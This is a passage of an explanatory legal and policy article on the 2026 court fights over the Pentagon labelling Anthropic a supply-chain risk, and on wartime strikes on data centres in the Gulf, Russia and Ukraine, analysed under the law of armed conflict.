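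Anthropic's case is weakest on future models. The company cannot alter a copy of Claude that the military already has, but it decides how to train the next version. AI improves so quickly that a military that could not accept updates would soon fall behind.

### The California ruling

The two lawsuits involved laws that define supply-chain risk differently. The law at issue in California, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise "subvert" it. It lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from its own sensitive systems. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, can apply to contracts across the government, and only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under it. Before the Anthropic dispute, the only publicly reported use of either law was in September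 2025, according to Lawfare.

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking, so a company that argues openly about contract terms does not meet the definition. She wrote that many technology suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, and that asking difficult questions does not make a supplier an adversary.

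The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained only stock statements that none were available. The Pentagon's own rules required the under secretary for intelligence to provide the risk assessment, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

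Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Hegseth had announced the designation within a day or so of Amodei's public refusal, and the designation itself came five days after the refusal. Hegseth's post attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Lin thought that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. They had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, kept negotiating after the designation, and then discussed working with the company on Mythos.

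The government answered that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this because the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years without complaint. Her reasoning is not conclusive, because the Pentagon's demand for an "any lawful use" term was new and Anthropic's refusal became public almost as soon as it became final. The timing alone therefore cannot show whether the refusal or the publicity provoked the government. Officials' written statements about the company are stronger evidence for her conclusion.

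Lin also found that imposing the penalties without notice or a hearing was a further violation. The penalties had already led more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it, and the company estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Her ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic in the ordinary way.

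### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to "deny" its function. Katsas and Rao read "manipulate" to include changes made for good reasons. They wrote that they did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company that trains a model to decline certain military tasks is manipulating it, even if the company discloses this in its terms.

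By the same reasoning, the judges accepted that the government could worry about Claude even if Anthropic had no kill switch or other remote access, because Anthropic shapes the behaviour of every new version and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Katsas had raised this argument at the hearing in May, when he said the model's unpredictability would still be a concern, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

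The majority rejected Anthropic's other claims. It held that Hegseth did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude in search of a milder remedy, and could choose a clean break. It also found that any failure to give advance notice had done no harm, because Anthropic had since presented its objections and Hegseth had rejected them on 3 June. The war also influenced the court's approach, at least at first. When the court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

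The two courts disagree mainly about the government's motive, and less about the statutes than their rulings suggest. Katsas wrote that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. But Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The appeals court reviewed only the formal designation under the 2018 law, whereas Lin also judged the posts by Trump and Hegseth, where the anger at the company is plainest.

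Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Courts often interpret a general word in a list by the words around it, and in this law "manipulate" appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Henderson concluded that "manipulate" therefore means deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security.

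The majority had a textual reason for its broader reading. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate", although it already had a narrower model in section 3252, which uses "adversary" and "subvert". But the broader reading has few obvious limits. Almost every software company decides what its product will refuse to do and changes the product through updates, so the definition could cover most of the Pentagon's technology suppliers. Whether a particular company faces exclusion would then depend mainly on the Secretary's view of it. CCIA, which represents technology companies and had supported Anthropic in the case, criticises the ruling for this uncertainty in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's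 statements about the law show a different purpose.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request, as did a group of former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians.

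The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and they may not be a good guide to how the judges will treat a wartime decision about military equipment.

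For now the designation under the 2018 law stands. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' defence work, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's order that those contractors stop dealing with Anthropic altogether.

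## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, Iranian drones hit data centres in the Gulf owned by Amazon, whose cloud runs Claude for some US intelligence work. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis on the US website Just Security, calls the strikes unprecedented and perhaps the first on commercial data centres by a party to an armed conflict. Nobody has shown publicly that these data centres were used for military work, so it is hard to say whether the attacks were lawful.

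### The first strikes

The first outage began at 4:51 p.m. in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon first blamed a "localized power issue" in one availability zone, according to a notice that the networking company Alkira relayed to its customers in *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). Amazon then said that objects had struck the building, amid reports of sparks and fire. The next morning, one of Amazon's zones in Bahrain lost power.

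About a day and a half after the first outage, Amazon attributed the damage in the UAE and Bahrain to drones. Drones had directly struck two sites in the UAE, and another had exploded near a site in Bahrain, according to Amazon's updates recorded in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) by Pingoru, an outage-monitoring service. It is unclear whether the drone in Bahrain narrowly missed the data centre or was aimed at something else. Just Security dates both UAE strikes to 1 March, but w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) puts the second on 2 March.

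The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires ruined more equipment. Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region largely stopped working. The third kept running, but some of its services faltered because they depended on the other two. Customers across the region had trouble with storage, databases and the control panel they would have used to move their data elsewhere. Amazon prioritised repairing the tools for copying data out, and advised customers to move to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region.

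People in the UAE lost access to services including banking and food-delivery apps. Amazon's data centres there were still not working normally on 11 March. Amazon first expected repairs in Bahrain to take many hours, then at least a day, and by 3 March it had stopped giving new estimates.

### Later strikes and the lists of companies

On 31 March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, threatened US technology companies in the region and named 18 firms as legitimate targets. The 18 included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon, Intel, IBM, Tesla, Oracle, Nvidia and the Emirati AI company G42, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain*. Iran also singled out Stargate UAE, a large AI computing cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi.

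Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, so Iran could at least point to a connection between them and the US military. That is harder to do for Tesla, which mostly makes cars. In any case, a list of companies is a poor guide to lawful targets, because whether a building is a lawful target depends on what it is used for, and one company may own hundreds of buildings.

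The next strike came a day later. Bahrain's interior ministry said civil defence crews were fighting a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack, but did not name the company. A person familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Regional outlets said the site, in Hamala, belongs to the Bahraini telecoms company Batelco and also houses Amazon equipment.

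On 2 April the IRGC said it had struck Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). The fire in Bahrain supports the claim about Amazon, but bne IntelliNews cites only the IRGC's statement for the claim about Oracle.

Iran made its next claims in July, after President Trump declared that a ceasefire was over and US forces bombed Iran for ten nights in a row. On 21 July the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify this (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*), and Amazon's public status page did not mention a new strike. Three days later the IRGC said it had destroyed what was left of the site, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

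### The data Amazon could not restore

On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones. Its statement, reproduced by the monitoring service StatusGator, also listed the other two zones as affected. One of those had still been working on 3 March, and Amazon did not explain what had changed there.

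The damage in Bahrain was worse. Amazon's whole region there was effectively offline after damage to several zones (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). The March strike had damaged only one Bahraini site, so later attacks probably hit Amazon too, although the company did not confirm the July strikes at the time. The database company MongoDB, which rents Amazon's machines, told customers that their systems in Bahrain were down and could not be moved or restored from backups there (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026).

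Amazon said most customers had been able to resume work in other regions, using backups or copies of data they could still reach. It did not say how many could not, or how much data they lost. It is replacing the damaged equipment but has given no date for reopening.

CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that availability zones offer little protection against an enemy that can strike several sites in the same region within about a day. Data copied to another country would have survived, but some countries require certain records to stay within their borders. In March, Amazon advised customers to consider such rules when choosing a new region.

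### Iran's reasons and the evidence of military use

Iranian state television said that the IRGC had attacked the data centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Taken literally, this makes little sense, because bombing a data centre reveals little about what its servers do. According to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026), the IRGC said more directly in April that the data centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence operations, and described its attacks on the companies as a response to the killing of Iranians.

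In July the IRGC again gave two reasons for the missile strike. It said the strike was retaliation for a US attack on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, in south-western Iran, and that the Amazon site played an important part in gathering intelligence for the US military. Retaliation alone does not make a civilian building a lawful target. The intelligence claim could legally justify an attack if true, but Iran has published no evidence for it.

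There is no public evidence that US forces, or anyone else fighting Iran, used the data centres for military purposes. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, but Just Security gives a good reason to doubt that it kept much data in the Gulf. Defense Department rules require cloud companies to store the department's data in the United States unless it is on the department's premises or an official authorises another location. Nobody has disclosed such an authorisation for Amazon's Gulf sites.

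According to Just Security, militaries would be more likely to use the sites to run AI models than to store data, because a nearby server responds faster. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a signal takes only a fraction of a second to travel to the eastern United States and back, while a language model may take several seconds to write an answer. When such a short delay matters, as in guiding a weapon, militaries usually rely on computers on or near the battlefield.

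The armed forces of the UAE and Bahrain might also have used the sites. According to Just Security, Iran's attacks started an international armed conflict with each country, so use by their forces would count as well. Nothing is publicly known about any such use either.

### Was a data centre a lawful target?

Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined Additional Protocol I, but its definition of a military objective binds them as customary law. The data centres Iran struck in the Gulf were therefore lawful targets only if they made an effective contribution to military action and attacking them offered a definite military advantage.

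A data centre can contribute to military action through its nature, location, use or purpose. Its nature and location rarely decide the question unless the armed forces built it for themselves or it stands on a military base. Otherwise, the answer usually depends on its use, meaning what the military does there now, or its purpose, meaning what the military intends to do there later.

A contract with the military does not make a company's buildings lawful targets. According to Just Security, the building itself must serve the armed forces or be virtually certain to do so in future. Amazon's Pentagon contract lets the military order services, but it does not show that any server in Bahrain was ever used to fill an order.

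Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US Military Academy, take a broader view of purpose in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), arguing that a contract for military use of a data centre's equipment can be enough to show that an enemy intends to use it. The disagreement has limited bearing on Amazon's case. A contract reserving one hall of servers in Bahrain for US forces would be strong evidence of the intended use of that hall on almost any view. The Pentagon's general cloud contract is much weaker evidence, especially as it requires data centres on US territory.

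Alcala and Nasu go further, suggesting that unusually powerful computers could qualify as targets because of their capabilities, before any army has used them. Applied freely, this reasoning would endanger nearly every large AI data centre in a country at war. They caution against presuming that a data centre is a target merely because it is a data centre.

If the military uses the site, an effective contribution is usually easy to show. Processing intelligence, planning operations or running AI for targeting would all qualify, but storing personnel files for an army's civilian park rangers would not. The Pentagon's law of war manual says the contribution need not be direct, but other authorities cited by Just Security say it must be real and closely connected to the fighting.

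Definite advantage is usually harder to establish. The attacker must expect a concrete military gain in the circumstances at the time, so a data centre that once trained a military model but no longer supports it does not qualify on that ground. The IRGC's claim of 24 July is hard to reconcile with this requirement because the IRGC had announced three days earlier that it had destroyed the site's central infrastructure, and it did not explain what military gain remained in destroying the rest. The gain might have been to destroy intact servers that engineers could reconnect.

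Under the prevailing view, states outside the treaty must also presume that a doubtful target is civilian, but they need not be completely certain that it is military before attacking. The acceptable level of doubt depends on the target's value, the chance of success and the harm a mistake would cause. The attacker must still reach a judgement before launching the drone, but in state television's account the investigation follows the attack.

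The March strikes look unlawful on the public evidence. Iran has not shown that the buildings were in military use, and its first explanation suggests that it may not have known whether they were. Just Security does not reach a final conclusion because too little information is public. If the buildings were neither in military use nor about to be, the strikes broke the rule against attacking civilian objects, regardless of whether the civilian damage was excessive.

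### When soldiers and civilians share the servers

If Iran could prove military use of one of the sites, the building would be a lawful target even though banks and delivery companies also rented space there. Lawyers disagree about whether the attacker must still consider the loss of the civilian servers.

According to Just Security, the United States and Israel take the view that the whole building becomes a military objective, at least if an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. A commander deciding whether the expected harm is excessive then does not count damage to the civilian servers inside, but must still count harm to people in the building and damage to the buildings around it.

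The opposing view is also widely held, and its best-known supporter is the International Committee of the Red Cross. Under this view, the building is a target, but the loss of its civilian parts still counts. The attacker would have to weigh the destruction of servers it could identify as purely civilian and look for a less destructive method. If a feasible cyber operation could cut off the military user and leave a bank running, the attacker would have to choose it over a bomb.

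The first view gives armed forces a simpler rule, which helps because a pilot can seldom tell which customer a rack belongs to. But it also means that thousands of civilian customers can lose protection for their equipment, without knowing it, because of a single military customer. And it gives the United States' enemies more freedom to bomb American companies' data centres. If Iran could show that US forces used the UAE sites, then under Washington's own reading of the law Iran could ignore all the civilian servers inside.

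On either view, civilian harm outside the building can count. If the loss of a data centre would foreseeably stop a hospital system and cause patients to die, the attacker must consider those deaths before striking. Inconvenience alone does not count, so a few days without a banking app would matter legally only if it led to something like severe hunger. It is unsettled whether a computer system counts as damaged if it stops working but nothing physical breaks.

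These judgements are harder because cloud companies rarely reveal which customers use a particular building. An attacker may have no way of knowing that a hospital depends on it. The same secrecy may also prevent the attacker from identifying a military customer, in which case it should presume that the building is civilian.

Copying military work to several sites also changes the calculation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an army runs a program for analysing intercepted messages in a commercial data centre with 12,000 civilian servers. If an enemy destroys the building, the army needs ten days to set the program up again elsewhere. If the army instead keeps a working copy at each of three similar sites, destroying one site interrupts the analysis for only two hours, while the program switches to another copy.

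| Attack (invented numbers) | Interruption to the army | Civilian servers destroyed | Civilian servers per hour of interruption |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The only copy | 240 hours | 12,000 | 50 |
| One of three copies | 2 hours | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| All three copies | 240 hours | 36,000 | 150 |

Hitting one of the three sites brings less than a hundredth of the military gain of the first attack, for the same civilian loss. The law sets no permitted ratio, but on the Red Cross view this second attack is far more likely to be excessive. On the US and Israeli view, the civilian servers do not count in any of the three cases, so the main question is whether two hours is a definite advantage. According to Just Security, hitting one copy still brings a small but definite advantage. Alcala and Nasu think the advantage may disappear, which would leave the building protected.

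An attacker might reply that it plans to hit all three sites and that the military advantage should be judged across the whole operation, an approach several states accept. It would then also have to count the civilian losses at all three. The copies help protect civilians by making a strike on any one site harder to justify, but they also put civilians at risk by bringing military work into three buildings instead of one.

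An army that rents servers must also take feasible precautions, which could mean using separate buildings for military work. Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained modular data centres that make this possible. Where separation is not feasible, Just Security suggests at least keeping military work away from servers that support hospitals or banks.

### New threats and the UAE's building plans

Iran's threats continued in the autumn, as talks on ending the war stalled. By 11 October Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had threatened to attack cables, data centres and AI facilities in the region if heavy fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that the threat to data centres and AI facilities covered seven Gulf countries. On 23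 October Reuters reported that Iran had detailed plans to cut undersea cables in the Gulf. Seven major internet cables run beneath the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). Cutting them could slow cloud services even if no data centre were hit.

On 30 November CNN published an interview in which Rezaei threatened the data centres that US companies are building in the Middle East. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). *Iran threatens to target US companies' data centers if war resumes* (i24NEWS, 2026) reported that he predicted a financial crisis worse than the Wall Street crash of 1929. Destroying unfinished buildings in the Gulf seems unlikely to cause such a crisis, though it could frighten people who have invested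 heavily in AI.

This justification is legally weaker than the one Iran gave in the spring, because harm to American households' savings is not a military advantage. The United States takes a broader view than most countries and treats as lawful targets some economic assets that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports, but Rezaei did not claim that the data centres would pay for the war. Unfinished buildings could be lawful targets if Iran had good evidence that armed forces were going to use them.

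Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The original plan was for a single site of about 26 square kilometres. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UAE now intends to build a network of smaller, hardened sites instead.

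Officials are considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones, such as military data centres, inside mountains. The new design would also include missile and drone interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling, according to *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (Cailian Press, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters report. Moving military data into a mountain would help separate it from civilian services, as the law encourages. Spreading out the rest would limit the damage from one strike, although training a large AI model works best when its chips are close together.

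Besides paying for these protections, owners have to buy separate cover for war damage or bear the losses themselves, because ordinary commercial property insurance usually excludes it. The Chinese newspaper Global Times reported that Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that Iran's threats would change what AI investment in the Gulf costs and where companies put it, but would not reverse the Gulf states' technological ambitions.

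Companies are still investing in the region. Microsoft promised in September to spend more than $10 billion on AI infrastructure in the Middle East by 2030. G42, which is building the Abu Dhabi campus, says that work is on schedule and that it continues to review the details for security. The $30 billion first phase, which includes Stargate UAE, is going ahead with added protection against air attack, and its first 200 megawatts of computing capacity were due to start operating by the end of 2026.

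## Russian and Ukrainian strikes on each other's data centres

In autumn 2026 Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's domestic providers, including phone companies, hosting firms and Yandex, which millions of Russians use for web searches, taxis and payments. Russia said its targets served the Ukrainian army, while Ukraine said it was retaliating. The Gulf data centres that Iran attacked, by contrast, belonged to a US company.

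Hackers had already attacked data centres in this war. In April 2024 a Ukrainian hacking group and the country's security service took down the Russian data centre OwenCloud.ru and destroyed 300 terabytes of data, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. The website described the attack as a response to Russian attacks on Ukraine's digital infrastructure. Bombing is harder to recover from because it destroys the machines as well as the data.

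### Russia's strikes on Kyiv

Russia's campaign began in September. An attack on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*. Two days later, Russian forces hit an office building that housed a data centre of the telecoms company Datagroup, but the company kept all its services running from backup sites. A strike on 26 September forced Cosmonova to shut down its data centre in another office building, and several television channels lost their broadcasts, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

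On 27 September Russia's Defence Ministry said it had struck data centres of Omega Telecom and the mobile operator Kyivstar because they provided high-speed internet to Ukrainian forces. It joked that its drones had forced Ukrainian soldiers into a "digital detox", according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026).

Two days later the ministry said Russia had struck two data centres in Kyiv, Parkovyi and one it called Bimobail, which it said processed and transmitted data for the Ukrainian army, according to Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Two Data Centers in Kiev and Cargo Vessels* (2026). On 30 September it said Russia had also hit the data centre of De Novo, a cloud company, because it was one of the main points for exchanging internet traffic on the army's behalf, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center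 Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026).

On 6 October the ministry listed four more strikes, one on Parkovyi again and the others on Ukrtelecom, Giga and Podolskyi. This time it said the aim was to reduce Ukraine's communications capabilities and disrupt military logistics and the control of troops, according to Xinhua's *Russia raids Ukrainian data centers* (2026).

Reporting from outside Russia supports part of this list. Antoniuk reported damage to Parkovyi, to Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom infrastructure, and to three hosting and internet companies the ministry had not named in these statements: MiroHost, Utels and Pautina. By 8 October Russia had hit at least eight major data centres across Kyiv, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026).

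### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

On the night of 8 October Ukrainian drones set fire to a Yandex data centre in Sasovo, a town south-east of Moscow. It was the first confirmed physical strike on a Russian data centre since the 2022 invasion. Ukraine's intended target was unclear at first, because the data centre shares a site with Sasta, a machine-tool maker that works for Russia's defence industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. That evening Zelensky described the strike as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, according to Feoktistov's *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner* (2026).

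The next strikes removed most of the doubt. Drones hit a second Yandex data centre, in the Kaluga region, on 9 October and a third, near the city of Vladimir, on 11 October. According to Benson's *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026), Yandex said that Sasovo had stopped working completely, Vladimir was offline and it had lost part of its infrastructure in Kaluga. Antoniuk counts five Yandex data centres in Russia, while *Data centre warfare* (2026), by the Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL), a research group at Aalto and Oxford universities, counts six large ones. On either count, Ukraine had hit at least half of them in four days.

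The following week Ukraine struck a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. By 23 October drones had also hit a server farm belonging to the social network VKontakte, bringing the total to five sites in five regions, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026).

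On 11 October, Russia also announced overnight strikes on more data centres, along with ports and ships, according to Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026).

### What stopped working in Russia

The best measurement is from the first day, when NetBlocks, which monitors internet traffic, found that connectivity on Yandex's network had fallen to around 70 per cent of normal after the loss of Sasovo alone. Yandex moved work to its other data centres, but warned that customers might not be able to start new servers and advised them to go elsewhere. It then lost one of those data centres and part of another within three days.

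More than 30 Yandex services temporarily went down, although search and taxis stayed up on the first day. Some users of Yandex's payment service could not reach their bank accounts. The failures also spread to companies that rented Yandex's machines or depended on someone who did. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* reports that Russian Railways, the mobile operator MegaFon, T-Bank and the classified-advertising site Avito had trouble on 8 October. It suggests that Yandex may have caused some of the knock-on failures by trying to shift the load between sites. DIESL reported that outages also affected airport websites and glucose monitors.

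How much data a customer lost depended on which services they had bought. Yandex copies files in its cloud storage across four availability zones, so the files could survive the destruction of one building. Customers are responsible for backing up their virtual machines, the rented computers on which companies run their websites and internal systems. Those who had neither paid for Yandex's backup service nor arranged their own backups could have lost everything on these machines, much like Amazon's customers who kept their data in a single zone in the UAE.

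The most valuable hardware at risk was Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, which it used to train neural networks. They ranked 101st, 134th and 161st in the world in June 2026. Two were at Sasovo and the third was at Vladimir. Export restrictions make their Nvidia A100 chips hard for Russia to replace, so the Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to set Russian AI back further. It is not known whether the machines burned. The open-source analysts Dnipro Osint estimated that fire had destroyed a third of the Sasovo data centre, so the supercomputers there may have survived. Even losing all three would barely affect the global AI race, because Russia was already years behind the United States and China.

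Experts told Euronews that repairs could take months or years. Meduza noted that rebuilding at Sasovo might make no sense while Ukraine could strike the site again, and that Yandex might spread its servers over smaller sites instead. Yandex has blurred its data centres on its online maps, but this is unlikely to help much because Ukraine already knows where they are.

### Data at home and data abroad

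Russia's "sovereign internet" rules forbid companies to store Russian citizens' data abroad, according to Feoktistov. A Russian company can keep copies of its customer records in several Russian cities, but not in, say, Kazakhstan. When Yandex's sites went down, the company pointed customers to three domestic competitors, including VK Cloud. VK Cloud's parent company also owns VKontakte, which Ukraine hit later that month.

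The rules only partly explain where Russian companies store their data. A company could obey them and still keep a copy in Russia thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, but 80 to 90 per cent of the country's commercial data storage is in its European part, mainly in Moscow and St Petersburg. Cost and closeness to customers probably account for much of that. DIESL cites Western sanctions as another cause, since they would have made it hard for many Russian companies to rent servers from Amazon or Microsoft even if Russian law had allowed it.

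Klonowska and Schmitt argue in Just Security's *Data Centers at War* (2026) that peacetime choices about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face in a war. Russia left much of the protection to owners, and the state can seize the business of an owner who fails to guard a data centre against drones. This asks a lot of a hosting company, since Ukrainian drones have got through Moscow's three rings of air defence. After the strikes, Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, promised help from the Defence Ministry. Soldiers and anti-aircraft guns are lawful targets wherever they are, so using them to guard a data centre could also draw fire towards it.

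DIESL concludes that Ukraine's move to foreign clouds in 2022 leaves Russia more exposed than Ukraine. This is partly because of geography, but also because Russia could not bomb Ukraine's records abroad without risking war with NATO, whereas Ukraine could bomb Yandex without bringing any new country into the war.

Storing data in foreign clouds did not protect Ukrainians from the September outages, because many of Russia's targets were telecoms sites. A household in Kyiv with no internet connection cannot use a tax register, even if it is stored safely in Frankfurt. Ukrainian officials now want to move equipment underground as well as send more data abroad.

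DIESL's own figures also suggest that strikes on Yandex can do only limited damage to the Russian state. Only about 5 per cent of public-sector domains appear to depend directly on the company. This count can miss internal systems, but it is consistent with the outages, which mostly affected businesses and their customers. Yandex's apps also faltered in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan after the Vladimir strike, and DIESL found organisations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova that use Yandex for email or for DNS, the system that directs internet users to the right server.

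### Russia's claim of military use

Russia's stated reason is of a kind accepted under the law of armed conflict, because cutting a network that carries orders to troops can bring a definite military advantage. Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom are big national operators, so the Ukrainian army has probably used them at some point.

In July, before the data-centre strikes began, Michael Schmitt stressed in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that an attacker must assess each object separately and cannot treat a whole sector or network as a target. Military traffic at Kyivstar would therefore not justify a strike on Cosmonova. The ministry's announcements, as Xinhua relayed them, named companies but offered no evidence about any particular building. If the aim on 6 October was to weaken communications across Ukraine, rather than the army's communications, it was too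 broad to justify any of the strikes. Schmitt and Marko Milanovic later examined both governments' arguments in Just Security's *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (2026).

The military gain is also doubtful in some cases. Datagroup's services never stopped, so hitting its building may have achieved very little. Troops near the front mostly connect through Starlink, so losing fixed lines in Kyiv would more probably have affected headquarters and supply offices. Russia may have had unpublished intelligence about specific military users, which the law does not require it to disclose. The law does require an attacker to have reasonable grounds for the attack, however, and the ministry's joke about a digital detox raises the suspicion that it also wanted to make life unpleasant for civilians.

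As with the Gulf data centres, lawyers disagree about whether one military tenant makes a whole office building a lawful target. Schmitt takes the minority view that the rest of the building stays civilian if the attacker can identify and hit only the military part. Alcala and Nasu, writing for the Lieber Institute, would separately assess three parts of a data centre: the building and its support systems, the servers and network equipment, and the data and applications. On any of these views, Russia had to weigh the expected harm to people working elsewhere in the building.

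### Ukraine's claim of retaliation

In July Ukrainian drones killed eight employees at two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. Zelensky said the warehouses supplied parts for drones and navigation equipment. If that was true, they would have been lawful targets, subject to the other rules of the law of war. After the first Yandex strike Zelensky spoke of retaliation, which does not show that the data centre had any military use.

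A vengeful motive does not make a strike unlawful if the target is a military objective. Ukraine could perhaps defend the Sasovo strike by saying that it was attacking the Sasta plant, in which case the fire at Yandex would count as incidental damage. That defence would not apply to the strikes on Kaluga or Vladimir. Ukraine might also have had evidence that Yandex's supercomputers trained models for the Russian army, but that would not obviously justify striking all three sites. For Sberbank's unfinished building, Ukraine would have needed evidence of planned military use, as Iran would for unfinished buildings in the Gulf.

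Benson places the strikes in a wider Ukrainian effort to damage Russia's economy by hitting infrastructure that its largest businesses need. Under the rules Schmitt describes, economic or psychological pressure is not a military advantage, even if it might push the enemy towards peace talks. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* notes that during the summer campaign Ukraine announced an operation against the retailer's payment systems and contact centres together with the warehouse strikes, which suggested that it was targeting the company as a whole. Three strikes on Yandex in four days look similar. They don't prove that Ukraine was targeting the whole company, because each site might have had its own military use, but Ukraine would need to show that use for each site.

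The historian Phillips O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects armies to treat data centres as effective and legitimate strategic targets from now on. This forecast is plausible, but it does not change the test for a lawful target or the duty to consider foreseeable injuries, such as those a diabetic might suffer when a glucose monitor stops working.

In the law of war, a **reprisal** is a normally unlawful act that a state commits in retaliation, to make its enemy stop breaking the law. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to it, so neither can justify bombing a civilian data centre by pointing out that the other did so first.

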